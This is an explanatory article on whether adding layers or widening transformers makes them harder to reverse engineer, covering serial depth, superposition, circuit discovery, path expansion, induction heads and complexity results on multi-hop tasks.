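# Does depth or width make trained transformers harder to reverse engineer?

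## What are depth, width and superposition, and what would "harder to reverse engineer" mean?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until the network predicts text well, but nobody writes down the procedure those weights end up carrying out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate values the network produces as it runs. Engineers can make a transformer bigger by adding layers, which increases its depth, or by enlarging each layer, which increases its width. These two changes may not make the network equally hard to understand. Comparing them requires careful definitions, because "depth", "width" and "harder" each cover several things that can vary separately.

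### How a transformer computes

The network first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary", every token gets its own vector, which runs through the network from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

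A layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part has several heads, which move information between positions. For instance, a head can copy the name "Mary" forward to the final "to". The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. The MLP then processes each position separately. It projects the vector onto a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back down. Since the MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it, one layer can perform two steps in sequence.

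### Layers and serial steps

People often use "depth" for both layer count and serial depth, which can differ greatly. Layer count is the number of these blocks. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. It traced how one model closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The MLP in the first layer flags the opening mark and records whether it is single or double. An attention head in the eleventh layer attends to that mark and copies its type to the place where the string must close. Between these layers, the residual stream only carries the information forward. The model therefore uses two steps, the second dependent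 on the first, although it has at least eleven layers.

Completing the sentence about Mary and John takes a longer chain. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, arrives at "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Later heads use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and the heads after those copy the remaining name. One way of detecting the repetition needs two heads in succession, the second of which is an induction head, so the longest chain in this account has four attention steps, spread over the model's 12 layers.

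Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) also define serial depth formally, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, to study how much computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and define its depth as the longest path through the shallowest arrangement of such operations that computes the same function. Finding that arrangement is usually intractable, so they calculate an upper bound. In their example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has layers that contribute 2, 4 and 3 operations, for a total of 9. By the same arithmetic, doubling the neurons in both hidden layers raises the total to 11, because a sum over eight numbers takes only one more round of pairwise additions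 than a sum over four. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons to the original network raises the total from 9 to 13.

In full transformers, too, extra layers allow longer chains of serial computation, while extra width mostly allows more computation in parallel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) estimates the serial depth of a standard design at roughly L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the size of the residual stream and S the length of the text in tokens. With 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 tokens, the estimate is 2,464. Doubling the layers doubles it, while doubling the dimensions raises it by about 5 percent, to 2,592.

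These figures are the maximum an architecture allows, and a given behaviour may use only a small part of it. The depth each layer adds also varies between architectures. Sheffield and colleagues find a strong correlation between layer count and formal depth across open models, but Kimi-K3, which has a less standard attention mechanism, has significantly more depth per layer than ordinary transformers. A looped transformer that sends the residual stream through the same 60 layers twice has about the serial depth of a 120-layer model, but only 60 layers of distinct weights to inspect.

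### Width, features and superposition

A transformer's width includes at least three numbers: the dimension of the residual stream, the number of heads in each layer, and the number of neurons in each MLP. Index-1.9B, a small language model that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Index SLM Technical Report*, has a stream of 2,048 dimensions, with 16 heads and 5,888 MLP neurons in each of its 36 layers. Most of the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained also have a stream of 2,048 dimensions, but they have only eight layers, and each head has 16 dimensions, where 64 or 128 is common. Calling the two designs "equally wide" would hide most of the differences between them. More heads or neurons give a layer more units that compute, while a larger stream gives all the layers more room to pass results to one another.

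Researchers usually describe the contents of the stream in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token opens a string with a double quote", and researchers generally take it to be a direction in activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a direction as a feature only if it tracks the property and changing the direction also changes the behaviour that depends on the property.

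Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, only 2,048 directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. A network can use these extra directions to represent more features, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. As a result, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Superposition would explain why researchers find many such neurons, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, since these neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

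Superposition therefore depends on how many features a model represents relative to its width, so a wider model doesn't automatically have less of it. If the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions, superposition increases. Depth also matters because all layers share the same residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that a typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, as do the neurons above that read from it. Adding layers without widening the stream makes more neurons share the same dimensions, so a deep model may be confusing because of this crowding rather than because it computes in long chains of steps.

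### Finding a circuit and testing it

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out one behaviour. The simplest way to test whether a part belongs to a circuit is ablation, which means removing the part's output and seeing what the model can no longer do. Setting the output to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on its usual level. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

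Activation patching generalises this by running the model on one input, replacing a part's activation with its activation from a different input, and measuring how much the answer changes, for example how far the score for "Mary" falls relative to "John". Path patching does the same for a single connection, so it can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads.

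Doing this by hand is slow, and several algorithms automate it. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Barez and colleagues explain that it needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward runs and one backward run, but this approximation can miss effects that arise only when parts interact. Pruning uses an optimiser to learn which parts to switch off, balancing the size of what remains against performance on the task.

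Probing is a weaker test of understanding than reverse engineering. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. An investigator can test whether it does with an intervention, but a probe alone does not identify a circuit.

### Five measures of difficulty

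"Harder to reverse engineer" can mean at least five things. The most common measure is circuit size, the number of parts and connections in the smallest circuit that still does the task. Gao and colleagues prune each model until the remaining circuit just reaches a fixed loss (a penalty for poor predictions) on a task. They freeze everything else at its average and count the surviving connections. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Such counts depend on the target loss and on what is treated as a part. A node here is a single neuron or channel, whereas the GPT-2 small circuit consists of 26 whole attention heads, so their sizes cannot be compared.

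Search effort is the computation and working time needed to find the circuit. Even in models built to be easy to understand, Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, after 256 pruning runs to tune the search for each model and task pair. A small circuit can still be hard to find. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, and the researchers thought it possible to understand this circuit without examples of the task. Another of their circuits, which counts nested brackets, needs just 4 connections in simplified form. But its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers expected it to be difficult to trace without task examples.

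Localisation is the degree to which a few identifiable parts of a model carry out a function. The practical test is to ablate (remove) one part or a small group and see whether the effect reveals what it did. This test is misleading if other parts compensate for the removal.

The share of behaviour explained is how much of the model's performance the proposed circuit reproduces when the rest of the model is switched off. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

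Recognisability is whether a mechanism known from one model can still be recognised in a deeper or wider one. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly drove the answer, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names the way their counterparts in GPT-2 small do. An investigator who already understood GPT-2 small would have had a head start on GPT-2 medium, but would still have had some new work to do.

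The measures can disagree about a single model. In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 heads scores well on share explained, reproducing 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Yet when the researchers removed all three of the heads that copy the name to the output, the preference fell by only 5 percent, because eight other heads, most of which had seemed unimportant, took over the copying. Someone relying on ablation would have concluded that the three heads hardly mattered. In a stricter test, an algorithm searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model differ, and found gaps as large as 87 percent of the original preference. The circuit's score also overstates what the 26 heads do alone, because the researchers left every MLP running throughout, and the model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs above the first layer.

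The reason the backup heads exist is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Whatever the cause, backups require spare heads, which can come from more layers or more heads per layer.

### Comparing models fairly

GPT-2 medium is both deeper and wider than GPT-2 small, so differences between their mechanisms cannot be attributed to either dimension alone. Varying only the number of layers does not fully solve this problem. *DepthBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well architectures use their depth, notes that adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters and computation. A larger model usually predicts better, and a model that predicts better may contain more mechanisms simply because it can do more.

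One remedy is to hold the number of parameters fixed. A standard transformer has roughly 12Ld² + 2Vd parameters, where V is the vocabulary size. The first term counts the parameters in the layers, and keeping it constant while quadrupling the number of layers means halving the width. This kind of comparison can show which shape is easier to understand at a given parameter count, but it cannot isolate the effect of adding layers, because the deeper models are also narrower. If the total is fixed, the narrower model also has fewer vocabulary parameters and more parameters in its layers. Fixing only the number of layer parameters avoids this shift.

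*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) trades width for depth more cleanly. The researchers built families of models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters and offset extra layers only by shrinking the MLPs, leaving the residual stream and each layer's attention heads unchanged. Models of the same size still differed widely in ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.59 times as high for the one-layer model as for the best model in the smallest family, and 1.99 times as high in the largest. The best models had 5, 12 and 24 layers, in order of family size. Extra depth began to hurt performance once the MLPs had become narrower than the residual stream. Li and colleagues likewise found that moderately more layers at the same parameter count improved results, which is why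 Index-1.9B has 36 layers.

Researchers can instead match models by ability directly. Petty and colleagues also compared models at points in training where they had reached the same perplexity, so the deeper models came from earlier in training. Gao and colleagues matched loss when comparing weight-sparse models with ordinary ones, and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Without matched loss, the smaller circuits might only have reflected less capable models.

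Weight-sparse training also lets researchers separate the effect of width from the effect of the number of connections. In a dense network, every added dimension brings its own rows and columns of weights, so the two grow together. Gao and colleagues hold most weights at zero, so they can widen a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights exactly constant. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, which has so far limited this approach to small models and simple tasks.

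## Why does each added layer multiply the routes to be checked?

Transformers with attention but no MLPs are simple enough that researchers can write out a trained model's whole computation as a sum and count the terms, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021 for models with zero, one and two layers. Adding a layer multiplies the number of terms, because each existing term combines with each term from the new layer, whereas widening a layer only adds terms to the sum.

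### Zero layers and one layer

A transformer with no layers turns each token into a vector, then directly into logits, the scores for every possible next token. The whole model is the product UE, where E is the matrix that produces the vector and U is the matrix that produces the logits. No information moves between positions, so the model can at best store a bigram table, which records how likely each token is to follow each other token. Every larger transformer also contains the UE term, because the residual stream always carries the token's vector around the layers. In larger models, this term often represents pairs that general grammar does not predict, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

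One layer of attention adds one term for each head. A head forms a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to, and it attends most where the query and key match best. This query-key circuit determines where the head gets information, and a separate output-value circuit determines how an attended token changes the logits. In a one-layer model, both circuits act directly on tokens, so an analyst can multiply out the weights to get two tables per head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary.

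Together the two tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns made of an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the score of "mind". Because a head stores these patterns as two sets of pairs rather than one set of triples, a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also wrongly promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

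It is debatable whether this amounts to understanding the model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody could hold the contents in their head. More heads mean more tables, and a pattern may be missing from one head's table only because another head already covers it. Even so, an analyst can calculate each head's contribution from that head's own weights.

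### Two layers and the path expansion

A second-layer head reads a residual stream to which the first layer has already written, so an earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Q-composition changes what the later head looks for and K-composition changes which positions match, so both alter where it attends. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved.

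The multiplication is easiest to see for V-composition. Suppose an analyst runs the model on a text, records where every head attends and then freezes those attention patterns. Apart from normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, every head is now a fixed linear operation: it moves vectors between positions according to its pattern and multiplies them by a fixed matrix. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the heads in the first layer, and b₁, b₂ and so on for those in the second. Each layer passes its input along unchanged and adds the outputs of its heads, so the logits are

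U × (1 + b₁ + b₂ + …) × (1 + a₁ + a₂ + …) × E

where the 1 in each bracket is the unchanged copy. Multiplying out the brackets gives the path expansion:

UE + (all terms U a E) + (all terms U b E) + (all terms U b a E)

UE is again the bigram table. The terms with a single head have the same form as those in a one-layer model. Each term with both an a and a b describes a route through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call this pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its matrix is the product of their matrices.

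A small example has a one-dimensional residual stream, three tokens with values 1, 10 and 100, and two layers with one head each. Both heads attend only to the previous token. Head a, in the first layer, adds twice that token's value to the current position, and head b, in the second layer, adds three times the value. After the first layer, the third position holds 100 + 2 × 10 = 120 and the second holds 10 + 2 × 1 = 12. Head b then adds 3 × 12 = 36 to the third position, for a total of 156.

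The expansion splits this total into four routes: 100 straight along the stream, 20 through head a, 30 through head b and 6 through both. The 6 comes from the first token, two places back, though neither head attends more than one place back. Elhage and colleagues often found heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already carry information over that distance. In principle, composition could also produce more abstract patterns, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

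Freezing the attention patterns leaves out Q- and K-composition, which have their own expansions. An attention score is the product of a query and a key. With 12 heads per layer, the query and key of a second-layer head are each a sum of 13 parts, one from the token itself and one from each first-layer head, so the score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. In the third layer, the query and key have 169 parts each, so the score has 169 × 169 = 28,561 terms.

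### Routes and connections

At each layer, a route either passes through one of the H heads or bypasses them all, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ routes from input to output. The number of connections between heads grows far more slowly. It is H² × L(L − 1)/2, counting one connection for each pair of heads in different layers. The table applies both formulas to the same 24 heads.

| Arrangement of 24 heads | Routes from input to output | Connections between heads |
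|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 24 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 layers of 12 | 169 | 144 |
| 4 layers of 6 | 2,401 | 216 |
| 12 layers of 2 | 531,441 | 264 |

Between the second row and the last, the connections less than double, while the routes multiply by more than 3,000. The same contrast appears when a model grows. GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads give about 23 trillion routes through the heads and 9,504 connections between them. Doubling the heads in each layer would multiply the routes by about 2,600, while doubling the layers would multiply them by 23 trillion. The connections would roughly quadruple either way, to 38,016 with more heads and 39,744 with more layers, so by that count depth is only slightly worse than width.

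Which count matters depends on the search method. Ablating heads one at a time takes 24 tests for every arrangement in the table. Methods such as ACDC test connections one at a time, so the number of tests depends on the number of connections. That number is larger in practice because these methods usually treat a head's query, key and value inputs separately and include the MLPs. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) counts 3H + 2 direct connections in a transformer's first block, and a quadratic number once it traces the inputs of deeper blocks back to their sources. Even quadratic growth can produce too many connections to test one by one. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code, and calls such testing prohibitive for models of that size.

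The number of routes matters to an analyst who reads the computation term by term from the expanded weights, or who wants to explain complete routes from input to output. Most current work, such as *Query Circuits* (2025), avoids counting routes because it specifies a circuit by its connections, though these can still form many routes. A circuit with one head in each of ten layers, all connected to one another, has 45 connections between heads but 1,024 routes. An algorithm may find the 45 connections quickly, but a person may still have to work out which routes produce the behavior. Some researchers working on full-size models instead try to shorten the routes by using feature dictionaries that span several layers.

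Measurements on trained models show how many connections an algorithm can discard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) analysed 75 circuits in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The share of a model's connections in a circuit fell from 30.9 percent in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, to 2.8 percent in Pythia-1.4b. A smaller share does not necessarily mean a smaller circuit, because larger models usually have many more connections in total. Pythia-1b is an exception to the trend, at 9.1 percent compared with 4.4 percent for the smaller Pythia-410m. It has 16 layers to Pythia-410m's 24 and half as many heads per layer, so its circuits are a share of far fewer connections.

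In these circuits, 62.2 percent of connections skip at least one layer in Pythia-70m, which has 6 layers, and 88.7 percent do in Pythia-410m, which has 24. If connections joined random pairs of different layers, about 67 percent would skip a layer in the smaller model and about 92 percent in the larger one, so the observed percentages don't show that circuits in deep models favour long jumps.

### How much do the long routes contribute?

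A model may have half a million routes but rely on very few of them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in their two-layer model by measuring the combined contribution of its 144 virtual heads. They first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns frozen, saving each head's output instead of adding it to the stream, so only the direct route remained. In the next run they added the saved outputs to the stream, which restored the routes through one head but not those through two. Each further run adds routes one head longer, so the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

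In the example with three tokens, the successive totals would be 100, 150 and 156, so the virtual head contributes 6. In the real model, the researchers compared losses instead of totals and found that the virtual heads had a small effect. They concluded that anyone analyzing this model should focus on the direct route and single heads, especially those in the second layer.

This is good evidence about one small model, but Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. Normalisation also makes routes through different layers of deep models hard to compare, because it rescales the stream at every layer. In ordinary transformers, the MLPs further complicate the expansion because their nonlinear functions do not split into separate terms for separate routes, even with the attention patterns frozen.

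Routes can also make large individual contributions that add up to a small total. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divided the output of ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, among routes through two chosen layers. Routes that bypassed the heads in both layers, or passed through a head in only one, carried most of the output. Routes through a head in both layers added little in total, but only because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled. Removing all routes of one length together, as Elhage and colleagues did, cannot show whether the routes cancel or do nothing. An analyst could safely leave cancelling routes out of an account of the average output, but might need some of them to explain a particular prediction.

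### The induction head

The test on the two-layer model covered only V-composition, and the model's most important use of its second layer turned out to be K-composition. Elhage and colleagues found that it builds induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head predicts "Dursley" in these steps:

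1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Dursley" attends one place back, to "Mrs". It writes into the stream at "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. In the second layer, at the later "Mrs", the induction head forms a query from the current token, "Mrs".
3. The induction head's keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Dursley" stands for "Mrs". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
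4. The head's output-value circuit copies the attended token, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because each attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, not on the token before either of them. The mechanism does not depend on which words usually go together, so it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens. When there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and has little effect.

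Elhage and colleagues checked the explanation against the weights. If it is right, the query-key circuit must match identical tokens and the output-value circuit must copy them, and both properties should give the corresponding matrices mostly positive eigenvalues. Both matrices scored near the maximum on this measure for all the induction heads. However, a software bug caused an error in the original diagram of composition in this model. The corrected diagram shows more composition than they first reported. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simplest account of the circuit was incomplete even with only two layers.

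Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). His team reliably found induction heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. The researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the loss caused by ablating the head this recovered. The previous-token head, in the first layer, matched its textbook description almost exactly, since attending one place back recovered 99 percent. The induction head, which depends on it, matched noticeably less well. A rule that attended to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65 percent. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10 percent, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

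### From two layers to forty

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the tendency of a model to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Among the 34 models they studied, those with at least two layers changed abruptly early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither the abrupt change nor induction heads.

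One experiment tested whether in-context learning requires a second layer or only the step that the second layer makes possible. The researchers changed the architecture so that each key could combine the current token's key with the previous token's, which normally takes a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they had without it. The ordinary one-layer model therefore lacked access to the preceding token when computing its keys, and adding a second layer is only one way to provide that access.

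The strongest evidence comes from ablations, which cover only small models with one to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were responsible for most of it. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which have up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes more compute, so they estimate that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33.

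For the large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational. Other kinds of composition might form in the same period, and a larger model has more heads available to form them. Olsson and colleagues attribute the difficulty of determining the exact circuitry to two things, the number of layers and the MLPs. Their full-scale models do not isolate the effect of layers, because the residual stream also widened, from 512 dimensions at 4 layers to 5,120 at 40.

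Finding induction heads in large models is much easier than explaining everything they do. A simple test on repeated random tokens finds them in models of every size. They formed in the last layer of the small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the models with 24 and 40 layers. Some heads in the 40-layer model that passed the test also matched words with their translations in another language. Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads apply the same matching to more abstract features prepared by earlier layers, but they could not trace the computation. They also saw signs that induction heads in GPT-2 can arise from a different kind of composition, in which an earlier head passes along the position of the current token's previous occurrence and a later head uses it in its query.

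### Tracing a circuit through four layers

In 2023, researchers traced a longer chain in a four-layer attention-only model trained on English text and Python code. The model can complete a docstring, the description that follows the first line of a Python function. If a function has the arguments "load, size, files" and its docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next name should be "files".

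The model solves this by matching two copies of "size". In the function's first line, a second-layer head copies "size" to the comma after it, and a third-layer head copies it from there to the position of "files". In the docstring, the same second-layer head acts as an induction head and copies "size" to the position where the next name belongs. Two fourth-layer heads then use these copies to attend to "files" and copy it to the output.

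The researchers avoided checking every route by changing one piece of information at a time, first the answer, then the names in the function's first line and then those in the docstring, and using activation patching to find the heads through which each change took effect. This missed two first-layer heads because their outputs, though important, did not differ between the prompts. The researchers looked for one of these heads because they already knew from the two-layer result that an induction head needs a previous-token head below it, which made this deeper model easier to analyse.

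The explanation was still incomplete. On a version of the task with extra arguments, the full model was right 56 percent of the time and the eight-head circuit 42 percent, where chance was 17 percent. Adding three more heads raised the circuit to 58 percent, but the researchers had not worked out what all of these heads do. The second-layer head with two jobs also shows that labelling a head by a single function can mislead.

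The circuit seemed to need only three levels of composition, yet the three-layer attention-only model from the same series could not do the task, while a three-layer model with MLPs could. The person who trained the models thought the attention-only model might have lacked data or capacity, and expected it to succeed with more width or heads.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) compared depth and width more directly, using a symbolic version of the task about Mary and John. A model with one layer of two heads, trained only on this task, solved it perfectly, so the task does not need several layers, though some tasks provably favour them. One head contributed additively and the other contrastively, and together they selected the right name. A model with two layers of one head each performed comparably, mainly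 through query and key composition. Although both models have two heads, the formula gives three routes for the wide one and four for the deep one. GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary text, uses 26 heads for the English version. At this scale, the training data evidently affects the size of the circuit far more than the arrangement of the heads does.

### Reading composition from the weights

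If the weights revealed which heads compose, an analyst could narrow the search before running the model. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this. It is the size of the product of one head's write matrix and a later head's read matrix, divided by the sizes of the two matrices. A high score means that the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to.

The score worked in toy models, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) found that it was mostly noise in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They improved the score by using singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In one of the heads that steer attention away from "John", a component's score with a later name-copying head was five standard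 deviations above the first head's average. Removing the best-scoring component from one of these steering heads usually weakened the steering by 7 to 14 percent.

Merullo and colleagues started from one such component and recovered much of the known circuit for the Mary and John task from the weights alone. The number of comparisons this method needs depends on the number of pairs of heads, not the number of routes. Scoring every component of every head against every later head in GPT-2 small would take about 608,000 comparisons, none of which requires running the model.

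But the method has large gaps. It revealed channels for query and value composition but not for the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, which is the best-understood case of composition in small models. Merullo and colleagues also relied heavily on others' earlier findings on GPT-2 small. Their query and key scores do not apply directly to models with rotary position embeddings, a common design in which the match between query and key depends on the distance between tokens.

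Weights can be hard to read even in a model with one layer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which Anthropic published in 2026, expanded such a model by replacing its MLP with a trained approximation made of 4,096 more interpretable features. The researchers then calculated the direct weights between tokens, positions, features and logits, which the original model stores in compressed form because everything must pass through a 256-dimensional stream. The expansion turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million.

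Many of the expanded weights were misleading. On the direct route from the token "IN", the largest weight promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers attribute such weights to superposition, in which so many connections share the narrow stream that some arise as side effects. Deleting the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on the model's output worsened its predictions by only 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent worsened them by 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent is still about 50 million weights, all in a single layer, or about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

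## Which tasks force a computation into several serial steps?

Counting routes shows how complicated a deep model could be, but a given task may need only a few of those routes. Complexity theorists start from the task and look for the smallest model that could perform it. Sometimes they can prove that a model with fewer layers would fail, or that extra width could make up for the missing layers. If a task requires a long chain of steps, every model that performs the task must contain such a chain, and an analyst has to follow it.

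### Induction in one layer

An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a single layer can do the same job only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, where size is the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision in each number. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay constant, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

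The proof treats the model as a way of sending a message. Alice has a list of bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, and Bob wants the third, but Alice does not know which. Together they form the sequence 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?, where Alice's bits fill the even positions and Bob has put a question mark before the bit he wants. At the final question mark, a model performing induction must output the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit. A head outputs a weighted average over positions, so Alice's bits affect it only through their own average and their total weight. Alice can calculate both without knowing Bob's choice and send them to him. If the model is always right, Bob can recover any bit from this message, so the message must be at least as long as Alice's list. The message's length is roughly the number of heads times the dimension times the precision.

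A second layer removes the problem because the first layer can label each bit with the token before it. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough when the head must match several preceding tokens instead of one.

The bound rules out little at ordinary sizes. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is 147,456, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the layer could handle a few thousand tokens by packing them into its averages and decoding them afterwards. In practice, one-layer models seem to have trouble learning any solution. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), Xu, Cheng and colleagues trained models with about 20 million parameters on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn induction. A two-layer model learned it perfectly, and a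 four-layer model learned it no faster.

Xu and colleagues then changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. In KV shifting attention, each head mixes the key and value at every position with those at the previous position, in proportions set by four learned numbers. If a head takes its keys entirely from the previous position and its values from the current one, it can match "Mrs" and copy "Dursley" in a single layer. Olsson and colleagues had earlier tried mixing only the keys.

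The one-layer version learned the task much faster than the standard two-layer model. It also needs less width, because a known two-layer construction uses twice as many dimensions to hold the previous token alongside the current one in the residual stream. When the researchers cut the hidden size from 1,024 to 8, the standard two-layer model did very poorly. The one-layer version should also be easier to analyze, because an analyst can read a head's four mixing numbers directly instead of searching the layer below for a previous-token head.

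### Eight hops in five layers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, chained the induction task into a k-hop task. The model starts at the last token, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token and moves to the position just after it. It repeats this from each new position until it has made k hops, and the answer is the token it lands on.

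In the 17-letter string "hi gh fg ef de cd bc ab a" (spaces added for readability), the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b" at position 16, so the first hop leads there. The previous "b" is followed by "c" at position 14, so the second hop leads there. The next five hops lead to positions 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the eighth reaches position 2, so the answer is "i".

Every position can look up its own next hop at the same time. The model can then join these pointers, and each further layer doubles the distance they cover. Making one hop per layer would instead take nine layers, including a first layer that copies each token to the next position.

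| Layer | Where position 17 attends | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 16 | The preceding token |
| 2 | Position 16 | Its one-hop pointer, to 16 |
| 3 | Position 16 | Its two-hop pointer, to 14 |
| 4 | Position 14 | Its four-hop pointer, to 10 |
| 5 | Position 10 | Its eight-hop pointer, to 2, and the letter "i" |

Before the last step, the model has already computed at position 10 that four hops from there lead to position 2, so in the last step position 17 only has to copy that result. An analyst looking for eight successive hops in this model would not find them.

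By the theorem, a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down) can solve the k-hop task. It needs only one head per layer and a residual stream of constant dimension, if the alphabet is no larger than the length of the text. The theorem also assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of that length and that the model can apply any function to the vector at a single position, so the restriction is on how positions exchange information.

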